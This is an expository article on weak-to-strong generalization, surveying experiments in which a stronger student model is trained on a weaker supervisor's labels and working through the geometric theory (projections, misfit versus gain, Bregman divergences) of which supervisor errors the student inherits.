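# The geometry of what a student model inherits from an imperfect supervisor

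## Training on the labels of a flawed supervisor

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with the animal they show, exam answers with their marks, or pairs of chatbot replies with a record of which one a person preferred. The source of the labels is the supervisor, and the model trained on them is the student. (Papers also call the supervisor the teacher or the weak model.) Supervisors make mistakes, and many of them follow a pattern. For example, a tired marker may favour long answers, and a small language model may mislabel sentences with double negatives. The training data contains no other information about the right answers, so one would expect the student to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct labels.

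A student trained on a flawed supervisor's labels often copies only some of the supervisor's mistakes. A capable student can even end up more accurate than its supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the usual explanation, which is that a student takes on the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. It is harder to say which parts a particular student will take on from a particular supervisor.

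### The GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiment

Developers steer language models largely by asking people to rate outputs and then training on the ratings. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, the raters cannot tell whether the code is safe to run, and their ratings become the labels of a flawed supervisor. Nobody in 2023 had a superhuman model to test this on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023).

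They fine-tuned the small model on true labels and collected its predictions on fresh examples. They then fine-tuned the large model on those predictions alone. As a ceiling, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

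(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A recovered fraction of zero means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and one means that it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

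On 22 language tasks that Burns and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions, a GPT-4 student trained on GPT-2-level labels typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. Students did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to real oversight, in which a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

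Burns and colleagues greatly improved results on the language tasks by adding a confidence term to the training loss. The standard loss pulls the student's probabilities towards the supervisor's. With the added term, the student trains towards a blend of the supervisor's probability, with weight 1 − α, and its own current answer, rounded to yes or no, with weight α. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 while the student's answer rounds to "yes". With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is much nearer the student's answer than the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, the term was slightly harmful on balance. The method also used outside knowledge of the balance of the true labels, because the rounding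 threshold was set so that half of every batch came out as "yes".

Those scores measure how much error the students removed, but not which errors they kept. To find out, Burns and colleagues counted how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. With the plain loss, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some of its errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. The confidence term lowered agreement mainly on the questions the supervisor got wrong. More surprisingly, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

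The copying also took time. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true labels often rose at first, then started falling well before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered. This isn't a practical method, because finding that moment requires the true labels.

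In an appendix, Burns and colleagues held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of mistakes it made. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal features for a set of science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When they replaced those labels with true labels flipped at random to give the same error rate, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They then added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that supervisor had before the flips, discarding the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

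In a cruder test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into every question, which made copying trivial. The average share recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with the plain loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. They took this as a warning about their main results. Their students had not been specifically trained to predict a small model's answers, but human errors may be easy for future models to predict, and therefore to copy, because those models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing.

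The basic effect seen with GPT-4 in 2023 has held up with newer models, but the remedies have held up less well. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, found weak-to-strong generalization across 21 language datasets with a Qwen1.5 supervisor and a Llama 3 student. It tried several changes to training, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent benefit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports results on test texts that differ in kind from the training texts. Plain training recovered about 11% of the gap for a pair of Llama models and 30% for a pair of Qwen models, while training with the confidence term recovered only 0.5% and 18%. These gaps are only about four percentage points wide, so 11% of one is less than half a point of accuracy.

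In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report a much higher figure. They had nine Claude agents search for better training methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent a week tuning four earlier methods. However, the agents could submit unlimited predictions to a server that graded them against the true labels, and no such server will be available for work that people cannot grade. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and that a trial on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 produced no statistically significant improvement. Since a method can evidently do very well on one combination of supervisor, student and data and poorly on another, it would help to know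 what happens to each kind of error.

### Functions as points

Most later theory builds on the geometric picture in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024).

A courier charges two euros per parcel plus two euros per kilogram, so parcels of 1, 2 and 3 kg cost 4, 6 and 8 euros. For these three parcels, a pricing rule is a list of three numbers, which is a point in ordinary space, here (4, 6, 8). A rule that gives different prices is a different point. With a thousand parcels, the point has a thousand coordinates and nobody can draw it, but distances and angles work as before.

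A loss measures how far apart two such points are. The simplest is the average squared difference across parcels. Apart from the averaging, this is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance. Other losses, such as those for probabilities, are less like distances and can change in value when the two points are swapped.

Now suppose the price list is missing, and a trainee has to learn the prices from a clerk. The clerk remembers the prices of the small and large parcels correctly but quotes 9 euros for the middle one, so the supervisor is at (4, 9, 8). The trainee, who is the student, can only use rules with a fixed charge plus a rate per kilogram. These rules form a plane in the space, and the clerk's point is not on it. Training picks the closest point on the plane, (5, 7, 9), which is a fixed charge of three euros and a rate of two. The correct rule, (4, 6, 8), is also on the plane,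 but it is further from the clerk's quotes. Its squared differences from them add up to 9, while those of the rule the trainee learns add up to 6.

| Parcel | Correct price | Clerk's quote | Trainee's price | Clerk's error | Inherited part | Discarded part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 kg | 6 | 9 | 7 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 kg | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The *target* is the correct function, which neither the student nor the people training it can look up. In the counter example, it is the missing price list. The *student class* is the set of functions the student can reach by training, such as the trainee's rules with one fixed charge and one rate. A target is *realizable* if it lies in that class. The courier's tariff is realizable, but it would not be if the courier added a surcharge for parcels over 2.5 kg. The trainee would then get some prices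 wrong even if the clerk made no mistakes. The *projection* is the member of the class closest to the supervisor, here (5, 7, 9).

The clerk's error splits into two parts. The *inherited error* is the part that remains in the trained student, here an overcharge of one euro on every parcel. The *discarded error* is the part the student cannot fit, here a zigzag of one euro down, two up and one down, which no fixed charge and rate can follow. *Misfit* is the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor after training. For the trainee and the clerk, it is the average of the squared differences 1, 4 and 1, which is 2. The *gain* is the supervisor's error minus the student's error, both measured against the target. The clerk's average squared error is 3 and the trainee's is 1, so the gain is also 2. Charikar and colleagues proved that under squared loss, with a realizable target and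 a suitably shaped student class, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. Misfit is useful in practice because anyone can compute it without the price list.

The student inherits one part of the supervisor's whole pattern of error across the inputs and discards the rest. The inherited part is not simply a subset of the wrong labels, because a mistake on one input can cause the student to make errors on inputs that the supervisor labelled correctly. In the table, the clerk was wrong about one parcel, while the trainee is wrong about all three, each time by less than the clerk's error.

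The size of the supervisor's error also doesn't determine how the student turns out. Suppose a different clerk overcharges every parcel by one euro and quotes 5, 7 and 9. This clerk's average squared error is 1, a third of the earlier clerk's, yet the trainee learns exactly the same rule from both. If a clerk instead quotes 3, 8 and 7, all of which are wrong, the trainee still learns to price every parcel correctly, because the error is pure zigzag. The science-question experiment had the same structure. A supervisor that uses the student's own features makes errors that the student can reproduce, like the steady overcharge, while random flips are close to pure zigzag.

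### Idealisations

The picture is exact only under conditions that no real training run meets in full.

One of them concerns which parts of the network can change during training. A neural network turns its input into a list of features, and a last layer combines the features into an answer. Charikar and colleagues keep the features fixed and train only that last, linear layer. They compare this to a speaker of several languages learning Italian by combining what they already know. In this setup, any blend of two reachable functions is also reachable, so the student class is flat like the trainee's plane. Burns and colleagues trained a student this way on image features, with labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier that is right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, against 74.9% with true labels. On their language tasks, training only the last layer gave the same broad trends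 as full fine-tuning.

Training only the last layer also gave weaker models. With true labels, it averaged 72% on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning, so the student must change its features to perform best. Li and Cai point out that once the features change, the trained student no longer depends linearly on the labels, and the error no longer splits exactly into parts that pass through training separately. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that, for classifiers, converting a network's raw scores into probabilities typically makes the class of possible students non-convex, even though much of the earlier theory depends on convexity.

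Another assumption is that optimisation is perfect, so that training reaches the closest point. In practice, developers stop training early or add penalties that keep the student near its starting point, so the student ends at another point in the class. These departures can be useful. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists heavier regularisation and early stopping, along with greater student capacity, among the existing explanations of why students beat their supervisors.

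The picture also assumes unlimited labels, so that the student is trained on the supervisor's answers to every kind of input in the right proportions. This is the easiest condition to approach, at least when the supervisor is a model, because a model can label as many new inputs as people collect. In the linear setting of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), enough unlabelled data can in theory reduce the error from fitting the labels imperfectly to zero, while the supervisor's own error passes one-to-one into whatever the student has learned.

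Burns and colleagues remark that with infinite data, plain training on the supervisor's labels should produce perfect imitation and a recovered share of zero. Yet the trainee had a complete set of quotes and still did not imitate the clerk, because the trainee's plane did not contain the clerk's point. The student class of a GPT-4-sized network with all its weights free to move may well contain a GPT-2-sized supervisor, or something very close to it. The closest point to the supervisor is then the supervisor itself, with no misfit and no gain. To the extent that this holds, the improvement Burns and colleagues measured must have come from limited data and incomplete training, which the picture leaves out.

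## Squared loss and the right angle between kept and dropped error

Under squared loss, the part of a supervisor's error that the student keeps is perpendicular to the part it drops, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole error. A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand.

### Three inputs and a straight line

Suppose the input x is −1, 0 or 1, each equally often, and the target is y = x, so the correct labels are (−1, 0, 1). The supervisor's labels are (1, −1, 3), so its errors are (2, −1, 2). The student can fit any straight line.

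On these inputs, the best-fitting line has the average label as its intercept, (1 − 1 + 3)/3 = 1. Its slope is half the difference between the outer labels, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The student therefore learns 1 + x, which gives (0, 1, 2) and is too high by 1 everywhere. The supervisor's error has come apart into two lists:

(2, −1, 2) = (1, 1, 1) + (1, −2, 1)

The list (1, 1, 1) is a constant shift, like the trainee's overcharge. The list (1, −2, 1) is a bend, up at both ends and down in the middle, which no straight line can match. The supervisor's mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3. The shift contributes 1 and the bend contributes 2. The inherited error is therefore 1, and the misfit and the gain are both 2, as they were for the trainee and the clerk.

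Squaring a sum gives the squares of the two parts plus a cross term, which is twice their product. The squares alone add up here because the cross terms cancel across the inputs: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 0. Two lists whose products average to zero are perpendicular, in the same sense as two arrows at a right angle.

Training produces this right angle. If the student's predictions were lower than the labels on average, raising the intercept would reduce the loss. If they were too low on the right and too high on the left, a steeper slope would reduce it. At the best fit neither change helps, so the remaining disagreement averages zero and has no linear trend, which makes it perpendicular to every straight line.

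The split also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose the middle input makes up two thirds of the data and the outer ones a sixth each. The supervisor makes the same mistakes as before, but now they average to zero (2/6 − 2/3 + 2/6), and the student learns y = x exactly. Predicting which errors the student will inherit therefore requires knowing the input frequencies as well as the supervisor and the student.

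### Any linear student class

The same argument works for any number of inputs. Let f be the target, g the supervisor and e = g − f the supervisor's error. Let ‖e‖² be the mean of e² over the inputs, and let ⟨u, v⟩ be the mean of uv. Two functions u and v are perpendicular when ⟨u, v⟩ = 0.

A student class is linear if adding two members, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another member. Straight lines form a linear class. So do the functions a network can reach when training changes only a last layer that puts no limits on its weights. For such a class, let P be the operation that takes any function to the closest member. P respects addition, so the student trained on g learns

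Pg = Pf + Pe

If the target is realizable, Pf is just f, and the student learns f + Pe. Its error is Pe, the inherited error. The discarded error is e − Pe, which is perpendicular to everything in the class, including Pe. Hence

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖e − Pe‖²

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side is the inherited error plus the misfit.

With three inputs, any error can be written as c times the shift (1, 1, 1) plus b times the tilt (−1, 0, 1) plus d times the bend (1, −2, 1), and its mean square is c² + (2/3)b² + 2d². A straight-line student trained to the best fit inherits all of the shift and tilt, however large they are, and none of the bend.

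### The proof for convex classes

The theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers a wider family of student classes, the convex ones. A class is convex if every blend of two members, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, is also a member. All linear classes are convex, but a convex class can also have edges, as does the class of lines whose intercept is at most 0.5.

The theorem assumes that the class is convex, that the target is realizable and that training finds the member closest to the supervisor. It then says that

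student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The supervisor can be any function. If the class also contains its boundary, it has exactly one member closest to the supervisor. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) point this out in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, where they extend the inequality to other losses.

Call the trained student s. The proof has four steps.

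1. Split the supervisor's error at the student. Since g − f = (g − s) + (s − f), squaring gives ‖g − f‖² = ‖s − f‖² + ‖g − s‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩. In words, the supervisor's error is the student's error plus the misfit plus a cross term. The theorem follows if the cross term is not negative.

2. Take a step from the student towards the target, to the point w = s + t(f − s), where t is between 0 and 1. The student is in the class, and so is the target, because it is realizable. The point w is a blend of the two, so by convexity it is in the class as well.

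3. Training chose s as the member closest to the supervisor, so w cannot be closer: ‖g − w‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖². Expanding the left side and cancelling ‖g − s‖² leaves 2t⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t²‖s − f‖² ≥ 0.

4. Divide by t, which gives 2⟨g − s, s − f⟩ + t‖s − f‖² ≥ 0. This holds for every t above zero, however small. As t shrinks, the last term vanishes, so the cross term cannot be negative.

Realizability and convexity both enter at step 2. Realizability puts the end of the walk inside the class, and convexity keeps the rest of the walk inside. If either fails, w may be a function that the student could never have learned, and the fact that training didn't choose it tells us nothing. (Xu and colleagues have since given a different proof that needs neither assumption.)

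In a linear class, the student can also step directly away from the target without leaving the class. Repeating steps 3 and 4 with a negative t shows that the cross term cannot be positive either, so it is zero and the gain equals the misfit exactly.

At an edge, the backward step may be unavailable. For the same three inputs and original labels, if only lines with an intercept of at most 0.5 are allowed, the student learns 0.5 + x instead of 1 + x. Its error is 0.25, so the gain is 2.75, while the misfit is only 2.25. The cross term accounts for the difference of 0.5. The angle at the student, between the directions to the target and to the supervisor, is now wider than a right angle. The limit on the intercept blocks half of the supervisor's shift, which helps only because the target lies on the permitted side.

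Charikar and colleagues say that, when the target is realizable, any misfit is "in the correct direction", meaning that moving from the supervisor to its projection never takes the student further from the truth on average.

### When no student can match the target

Real targets rarely lie exactly in the student class. For linear classes, the exact result for targets outside the class is only slightly more complicated. Let A = ‖f − Pf‖² be the smallest error any member of the class can have, which is also the error of a student trained on correct labels.

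The student still learns Pf + Pe. Its error is now Pe minus the part of the target it cannot fit, f − Pf. These are perpendicular, because Pe is in the class and f − Pf has no component there. So, as Li and Cai set out,

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

gain = ‖e − Pe‖² − A

Training on the supervisor's labels rids the student of the discarded error but adds error A from the student's own limitations. The student beats the supervisor only if the discarded error is larger than A. If the supervisor is perfect, the student's gain over it is −A.

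Li and Cai give an example with A = 2 and supervisors whose average squared error is 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another. If the direction with the larger error is outside the student class, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it is inside, the student's error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than the supervisors' 5. The supervisors are equally accurate in both cases, and a student trained on correct labels would do equally well in both.

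A more practical difficulty is that misfit no longer measures the discarded error, because the student also disagrees with the supervisor wherever the supervisor is right about something the student cannot represent. For example, with the supervisor's error fixed at (2, −1, 2), the student learns 1 + x whether we add half a bend to the target or subtract it.

| Target | A | Supervisor's labels | Misfit | Gain |
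|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −1, 1.5) | 0.5 | (1.5, −2, 3.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, −1, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0, 2.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the target bends the same way as the supervisor's error, so the two bends add up in the labels, and the misfit is three times the gain. In the bottom row, they partly cancel, and the misfit is a third of the gain. Judging by the misfits alone, one would wrongly conclude that the two students had improved by very different amounts.

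The general relation, which follows from an identity in Li and Cai, is

gain = misfit − 2⟨f − Pf, g − Pg⟩

The correction depends on how the student's disagreement with the supervisor lines up with the part of the target that the student cannot fit. The correction's size is at most 2√(A × misfit), and both bent targets in the table reach that limit.

Charikar and colleagues treat the non-realizable case in a second theorem, which covers all convex classes and students trained on a limited number of labels. It has the same form as the first, with error terms added to the right-hand side:

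student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + O(√ε) + O((C/n)^¼) + O((log(1/δ)/n)^¼)

Here ε is the same quantity as A, n is the number of labels, and C measures the complexity of the class. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if all the functions' values stay within fixed limits. Halving the terms in n requires sixteen times as many labels.

The √ε term looks much looser than the exact formula, where A enters without a square root. Some of this looseness comes from the proof, which applies the triangle inequality several times. But unlike the discarded error in the exact formula, the misfit used in the theorem can be computed without the target, and no bound stated in terms of misfit could avoid the square root. Even if the student class is very nearly right, with A only 0.01, and the misfit is 2, the gain can differ from the misfit by 2√0.02, or about 0.28.

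### Misfit and gain in experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, where they knew the target. A random five-layer network turned eight input numbers into 16 features, and each target was a random linear function of those features. They pretrained an eight-layer student network and a two-layer supervisor network on ten such targets, with 2,000 examples per target, and then froze the features of both.

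They then drew 100 new targets. For each one, they fitted the supervisor's last layer to 2,000 correct labels, used the supervisor to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and fitted the student's last layer to those labels. Across the 100 targets, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The same happened when they gave the student the true features, which makes every target realizable, and when they made both sets of features by adding noise to the true network's weights, with five times as much noise for the supervisor as for the student.

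The theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least the misfit. The near-equality is expected from the right angle, because a linear last layer gives a linear class, which has no boundary. The relation also held when one of three standard nonlinear functions was added after the last layer, which makes the class non-convex and takes it outside the theorem.

Next they swapped the roles, so that the network with better features labelled data for the one with worse features. The plots were mirror images of the earlier ones, and the student was less accurate than its supervisor by about the misfit. The formulas for linear classes explain why. When the supervisor is nearly perfect, almost all the disagreement comes from the student's limitations, so the misfit is about A and the gain is about −A. A misfit of 2 can therefore occur whether the student is better than its supervisor by 2 or worse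 by 2.

The size of the networks doesn't determine which case applies. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data to five targets with 250 examples each, the two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one. When the larger network was then trained on the smaller one's labels, its error exceeded its supervisor's by about the misfit.

The experiments on real data used three collections of molecules with measured properties: ESOL (solubility in water), FreeSolv (the energy released when a molecule dissolves) and Lipop (how readily it dissolves in fat). The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model for chemical formulas. The supervisors were eight two-layer models with internal vectors of between 8 and 96 numbers, compared with MolBERT's 768. Other experiments used text to predict scores for essays by learners of English and ratings in French reviews of public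 services. On plots of gain against misfit, the results for molecules again fell close to the line where the two are equal, and the results for text largely followed the same trend.

They also used the molecule data to test a rule for choosing among supervisors. The theorem caps the student's error at the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so they suggest training one student per supervisor and keeping the student with the lowest cap. The figures below are averages over three splits of the data.

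| Dataset | Vector size of chosen supervisor | Supervisor's error − misfit | Error of the chosen student | Lowest error among the eight students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picked the fourth best, whose error was 30% higher than the best student's.

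Two of the caps are negative, which is impossible for a squared error. For those students, the misfit exceeded the actual gain by about 2.3 on ESOL and 5.2 on FreeSolv, so the error terms of the second theorem must be large there, as Charikar and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking of supervisors can evidently be useful even when the cap is badly wrong.

Using the rule also requires the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without correct labels. A developer who has those labels could test the eight students on them directly. The misfit can be measured without correct labels, but it can't replace the rule on its own.

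### Errors that leave no trace in the misfit

Even when every assumption of the theorem holds, misfit measures only the error that the student dropped. The student inherits in full any error inside the student class, and that error doesn't change the misfit. In each row below, the target is y = x, the student fits straight lines, and the supervisor's labels contain the same bend.

| Supervisor's labels | Student learns | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Gain | Inherited error |
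|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2, 2) | x | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 3) | 1 + x | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −2, 0) | −x | 4.67 | 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| (10, 8, 12) | 10 + x | 102 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

The student in the top row is perfect. The student that learned −x ranks the inputs in reverse order, and the one that learned 10 + x is off by 10 everywhere. All four students still have an error 2 lower than their supervisors', as the theorem predicts, but that improvement is of no practical use when the supervisor's error is 102.

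In all four rows, the labels minus the student's predictions are (1, −2, 1), so the students have the same total misfit and disagree with their supervisors in the same places by the same amounts. Any statistic computed from the disagreements alone will therefore be the same in every row.

The labels differ between the rows, but nobody can tell which ones are right without knowing the target. Suppose a developer has the labels (1, −1, 3) and knows only that the target is some straight line. The misfit is 2, so the gain is 2 whichever line is the target. If the target is 1 + x, the student is exactly right. If it is x, the student is off by 1, and if it is x − 9, the student is off by 10. In general, as Li and Cai note, adding any function to the target and subtracting it from the supervisor's error leaves every label unchanged. The developer therefore cannot distinguish these cases, even with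 unlimited data from the supervisor.

With a realizable target, the supervisor's error must be at least as large as the misfit, because the student's error cannot be negative. A large misfit is therefore good evidence that the supervisor is poor, but a small one is no evidence that it is good.

This also makes it risky to look for supervisors that produce large misfits, an idea that Charikar and colleagues raise as an open question. A supervisor with a shift of 10 and a double bend produces a larger misfit than the supervisor in the top row of the table (8 instead of 2), but its student's error is 100 instead of 0. Li and Cai show that when supervisors are chosen by the largest gain, the student's inherited error can be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best choice.

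In the extreme case, the student class contains the supervisor itself. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks with a random, fixed first layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons and fits the true labels as well as that number allows, while the student has infinitely many neurons. If training runs to the end, the student reproduces the supervisor, including every error due to the supervisor's limited size. The misfit is then zero, as it would be with a perfect supervisor.

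## Bregman divergences and the two directions of training

Squared loss suits numerical quantities such as prices and solubilities. More often, supervisors judge whether an answer is right or which of two replies is better, and a model trained on such judgements outputs probabilities. Developers usually train it with cross-entropy loss, whose value changes when the student and supervisor swap places. The Pythagorean argument still works for losses of this kind, but it now has two versions, depending on which model comes first in the loss. The two versions need different student classes and limit different errors.

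### The gap between a curve and its tangent

Take a function φ whose graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, and draw the tangent at a point y. The graph lies above the tangent everywhere except at y itself. The *Bregman divergence* D(x, y) is the height of the gap at another point x:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − φ′(y)(x − y)

Here φ′(y) is the slope of the tangent. For points with several coordinates, the slope becomes a list of slopes, one per coordinate, and the last product becomes a sum of products.

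If φ(x) = x², the tangent at 3 has slope 6 and reaches a height of 21 at x = 5. The curve is at 25 there, so the gap is 4, which is (5 − 3)². In general, the gap at x between the parabola and its tangent at y is x² − y² − 2y(x − y) = (x − y)², the squared distance between x and y.

For probabilities, the usual choice is φ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at p = 0.5. Its slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p. Putting both into the definition and cancelling terms gives the KL divergence for a yes-or-no question:

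KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The tangent touches the curve at the second argument, so swapping the arguments can change the divergence. For example, KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.368, while KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.511. On a parabola, the gap between the curve and the tangent is the same in either order.

Cross-entropy loss is KL(supervisor‖student) plus the entropy of the supervisor's labels. The student does not affect that entropy, so *cross-entropy training* minimises KL(supervisor‖student). *Reverse-KL training* minimises KL(student‖supervisor). In both cases the loss is an average over inputs. As Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out, an average of Bregman divergences is a Bregman divergence between whole functions, so the results for points carry over to models. From here on, D and KL stand for these averages.

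### Pythagoras for divergences

Write y* for the slope of φ at y. Any three points then satisfy the *three-point identity*, which is also known as the generalised law of cosines:

D(x, z) = D(x, y) + D(y, z) + ⟨x − y, y* − z*⟩

To check it, write out the three divergences from the definition. All the φ terms cancel, and only the products remain. With the target f, the student s and the supervisor g as the three points, it reads

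D(f, g) = D(f, s) + D(s, g) + ⟨f − s, s* − g*⟩

Under squared loss, s* and g* are 2s and 2g, and the first step of the proof by Charikar and colleagues uses the resulting split. Under KL, they are log-odds, so the cross term multiplies a difference in probabilities by a difference in log-odds.

The rest of that proof also carries over, provided that the student is the member of its class with the smallest D(s, g), in which the student comes first. A short step from s towards f, covering a fraction t of the way, now changes the divergence from the supervisor by about t⟨f − s, s* − g*⟩, because s* − g* is the slope of D(·, g) at s. As before, convexity and realizability keep the step inside the class, so this change cannot be negative. Dropping the cross term from the identity gives the *generalised Pythagorean inequality*:

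D(f, s) ≤ D(f, g) − D(s, g)

If the class has no edges, the two sides are again equal.

The main theorem of Mulgund and Pabbaraju applies this inequality to weak-to-strong training. It requires a realizable target, a convex student class and a technical condition called sequential consistency: if the divergence of a series of points from a fixed point shrinks to zero, the points must converge to it. Squared distance and KL both satisfy this. There is no condition on how good the supervisor is. Training doesn't have to be perfect either, since a student whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible value satisfies the inequality up to any chosen tolerance. For KL, the result is

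KL(target‖student) ≤ KL(target‖supervisor) − KL(student‖supervisor)

Adding the target's entropy to each of the first two terms turns them into cross-entropies against the truth, the test loss most people report for classifiers. So under these conditions, reverse-KL training lowers this loss by at least the misfit.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same inequality in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They also gave a version for when the student is trained on n labels and its model class may not contain the target. The error terms in this version shrink as 1/√n, while those of Charikar and colleagues shrink as 1/n^(1/4), so halving them takes four times as many labels instead of sixteen times as many.

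### Convex in probabilities or in log-odds

Whether a class of classifiers is convex depends on which quantity one averages. Suppose a student takes a single feature x, equal to 1 or 2, and answers "yes" with log-odds w·x, where w is its only learnable weight. With w = 0, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 for both inputs. With w = ln 9, it is 0.9 for x = 1 and 0.988 for x = 2.

Averaging the probabilities of these two students gives 0.70 and 0.744. No student in the class produces both values, because the one that gives 0.70 to the first input gives 0.845 to the second. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the student in the class with w = ln 3, whose probabilities are 0.75 and 0.9. The class is therefore convex in log-odds but not in probabilities. The same is true of nearly every classifier with a trained last layer, since that layer produces raw scores and a fixed function (the sigmoid,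 or the softmax for several classes) turns them into probabilities.

This is a problem for the theorem on reverse-KL training, which needs a class that is convex in probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge the problem and avoid it by training a weighted average of many output layers. The guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary last layer, because the probabilities that linear functions produce after the sigmoid don't form a convex class. Yao and colleagues present last-layer training as a case that their theorem covers, but their argument relies on the convexity of the linear functions themselves.

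Cross-entropy training puts the supervisor first, so the inequality doesn't apply to it directly. However, every Bregman divergence has a twin in which the order is swapped and the slopes take the place of the points:

D(x, y) = D*(y*, x*)

For probabilities, the slopes are the log-odds z, and D* is the Bregman divergence of ln(1 + eᶻ). Swapping the two models is therefore equivalent to changing from probabilities to log-odds.

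Minimising KL(g‖s) is then the same as minimising D*(s*, g*), where the student is first again. If the class is convex in log-odds and contains the target, the generalised Pythagorean inequality gives

D*(f*, s*) ≤ D*(f*, g*) − D*(s*, g*)

Changing back to probabilities reverses the order in each term:

KL(student‖target) ≤ KL(supervisor‖target) − KL(supervisor‖student)

An ordinary last layer with no limits on its weights is flat in log-odds, so here the two sides are equal whenever a best fit exists. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves an equality of this form for exponential families, a large group of distributions that includes the softmax, using little more than the fact that KL is never negative. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem doesn't state this direction, but Xu and colleagues prove a related bound for it. *An elementary introduction to information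 geometry* (2018) gives a similar pairing, in which the closest point is unique in one direction if the class is flat in one set of coordinates, and in the other direction if it is flat in the other set.

| | Cross-entropy training | Reverse-KL training |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises | KL(supervisor‖student) | KL(student‖supervisor) |
| Class must be convex in | log-odds | probabilities |
| Does an ordinary last layer qualify? | Yes | No |
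| Error that falls by at least the misfit | KL(student‖target) | KL(target‖student) |

The names of the two directions are easy to confuse because machine learning and information theory use them differently. Machine-learning papers usually call KL(supervisor‖student) the forward KL. In information theory, as in Dymetman's note and *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023), minimising this same quantity over its second argument gives the *reverse* information projection. Mulgund and Pabbaraju use both conventions in one paper, calling the student-first projection "forward" and the training objective that carries it out "reverse KL". It is safest to check which model comes first in the formula.

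### When the usual test loss gets worse

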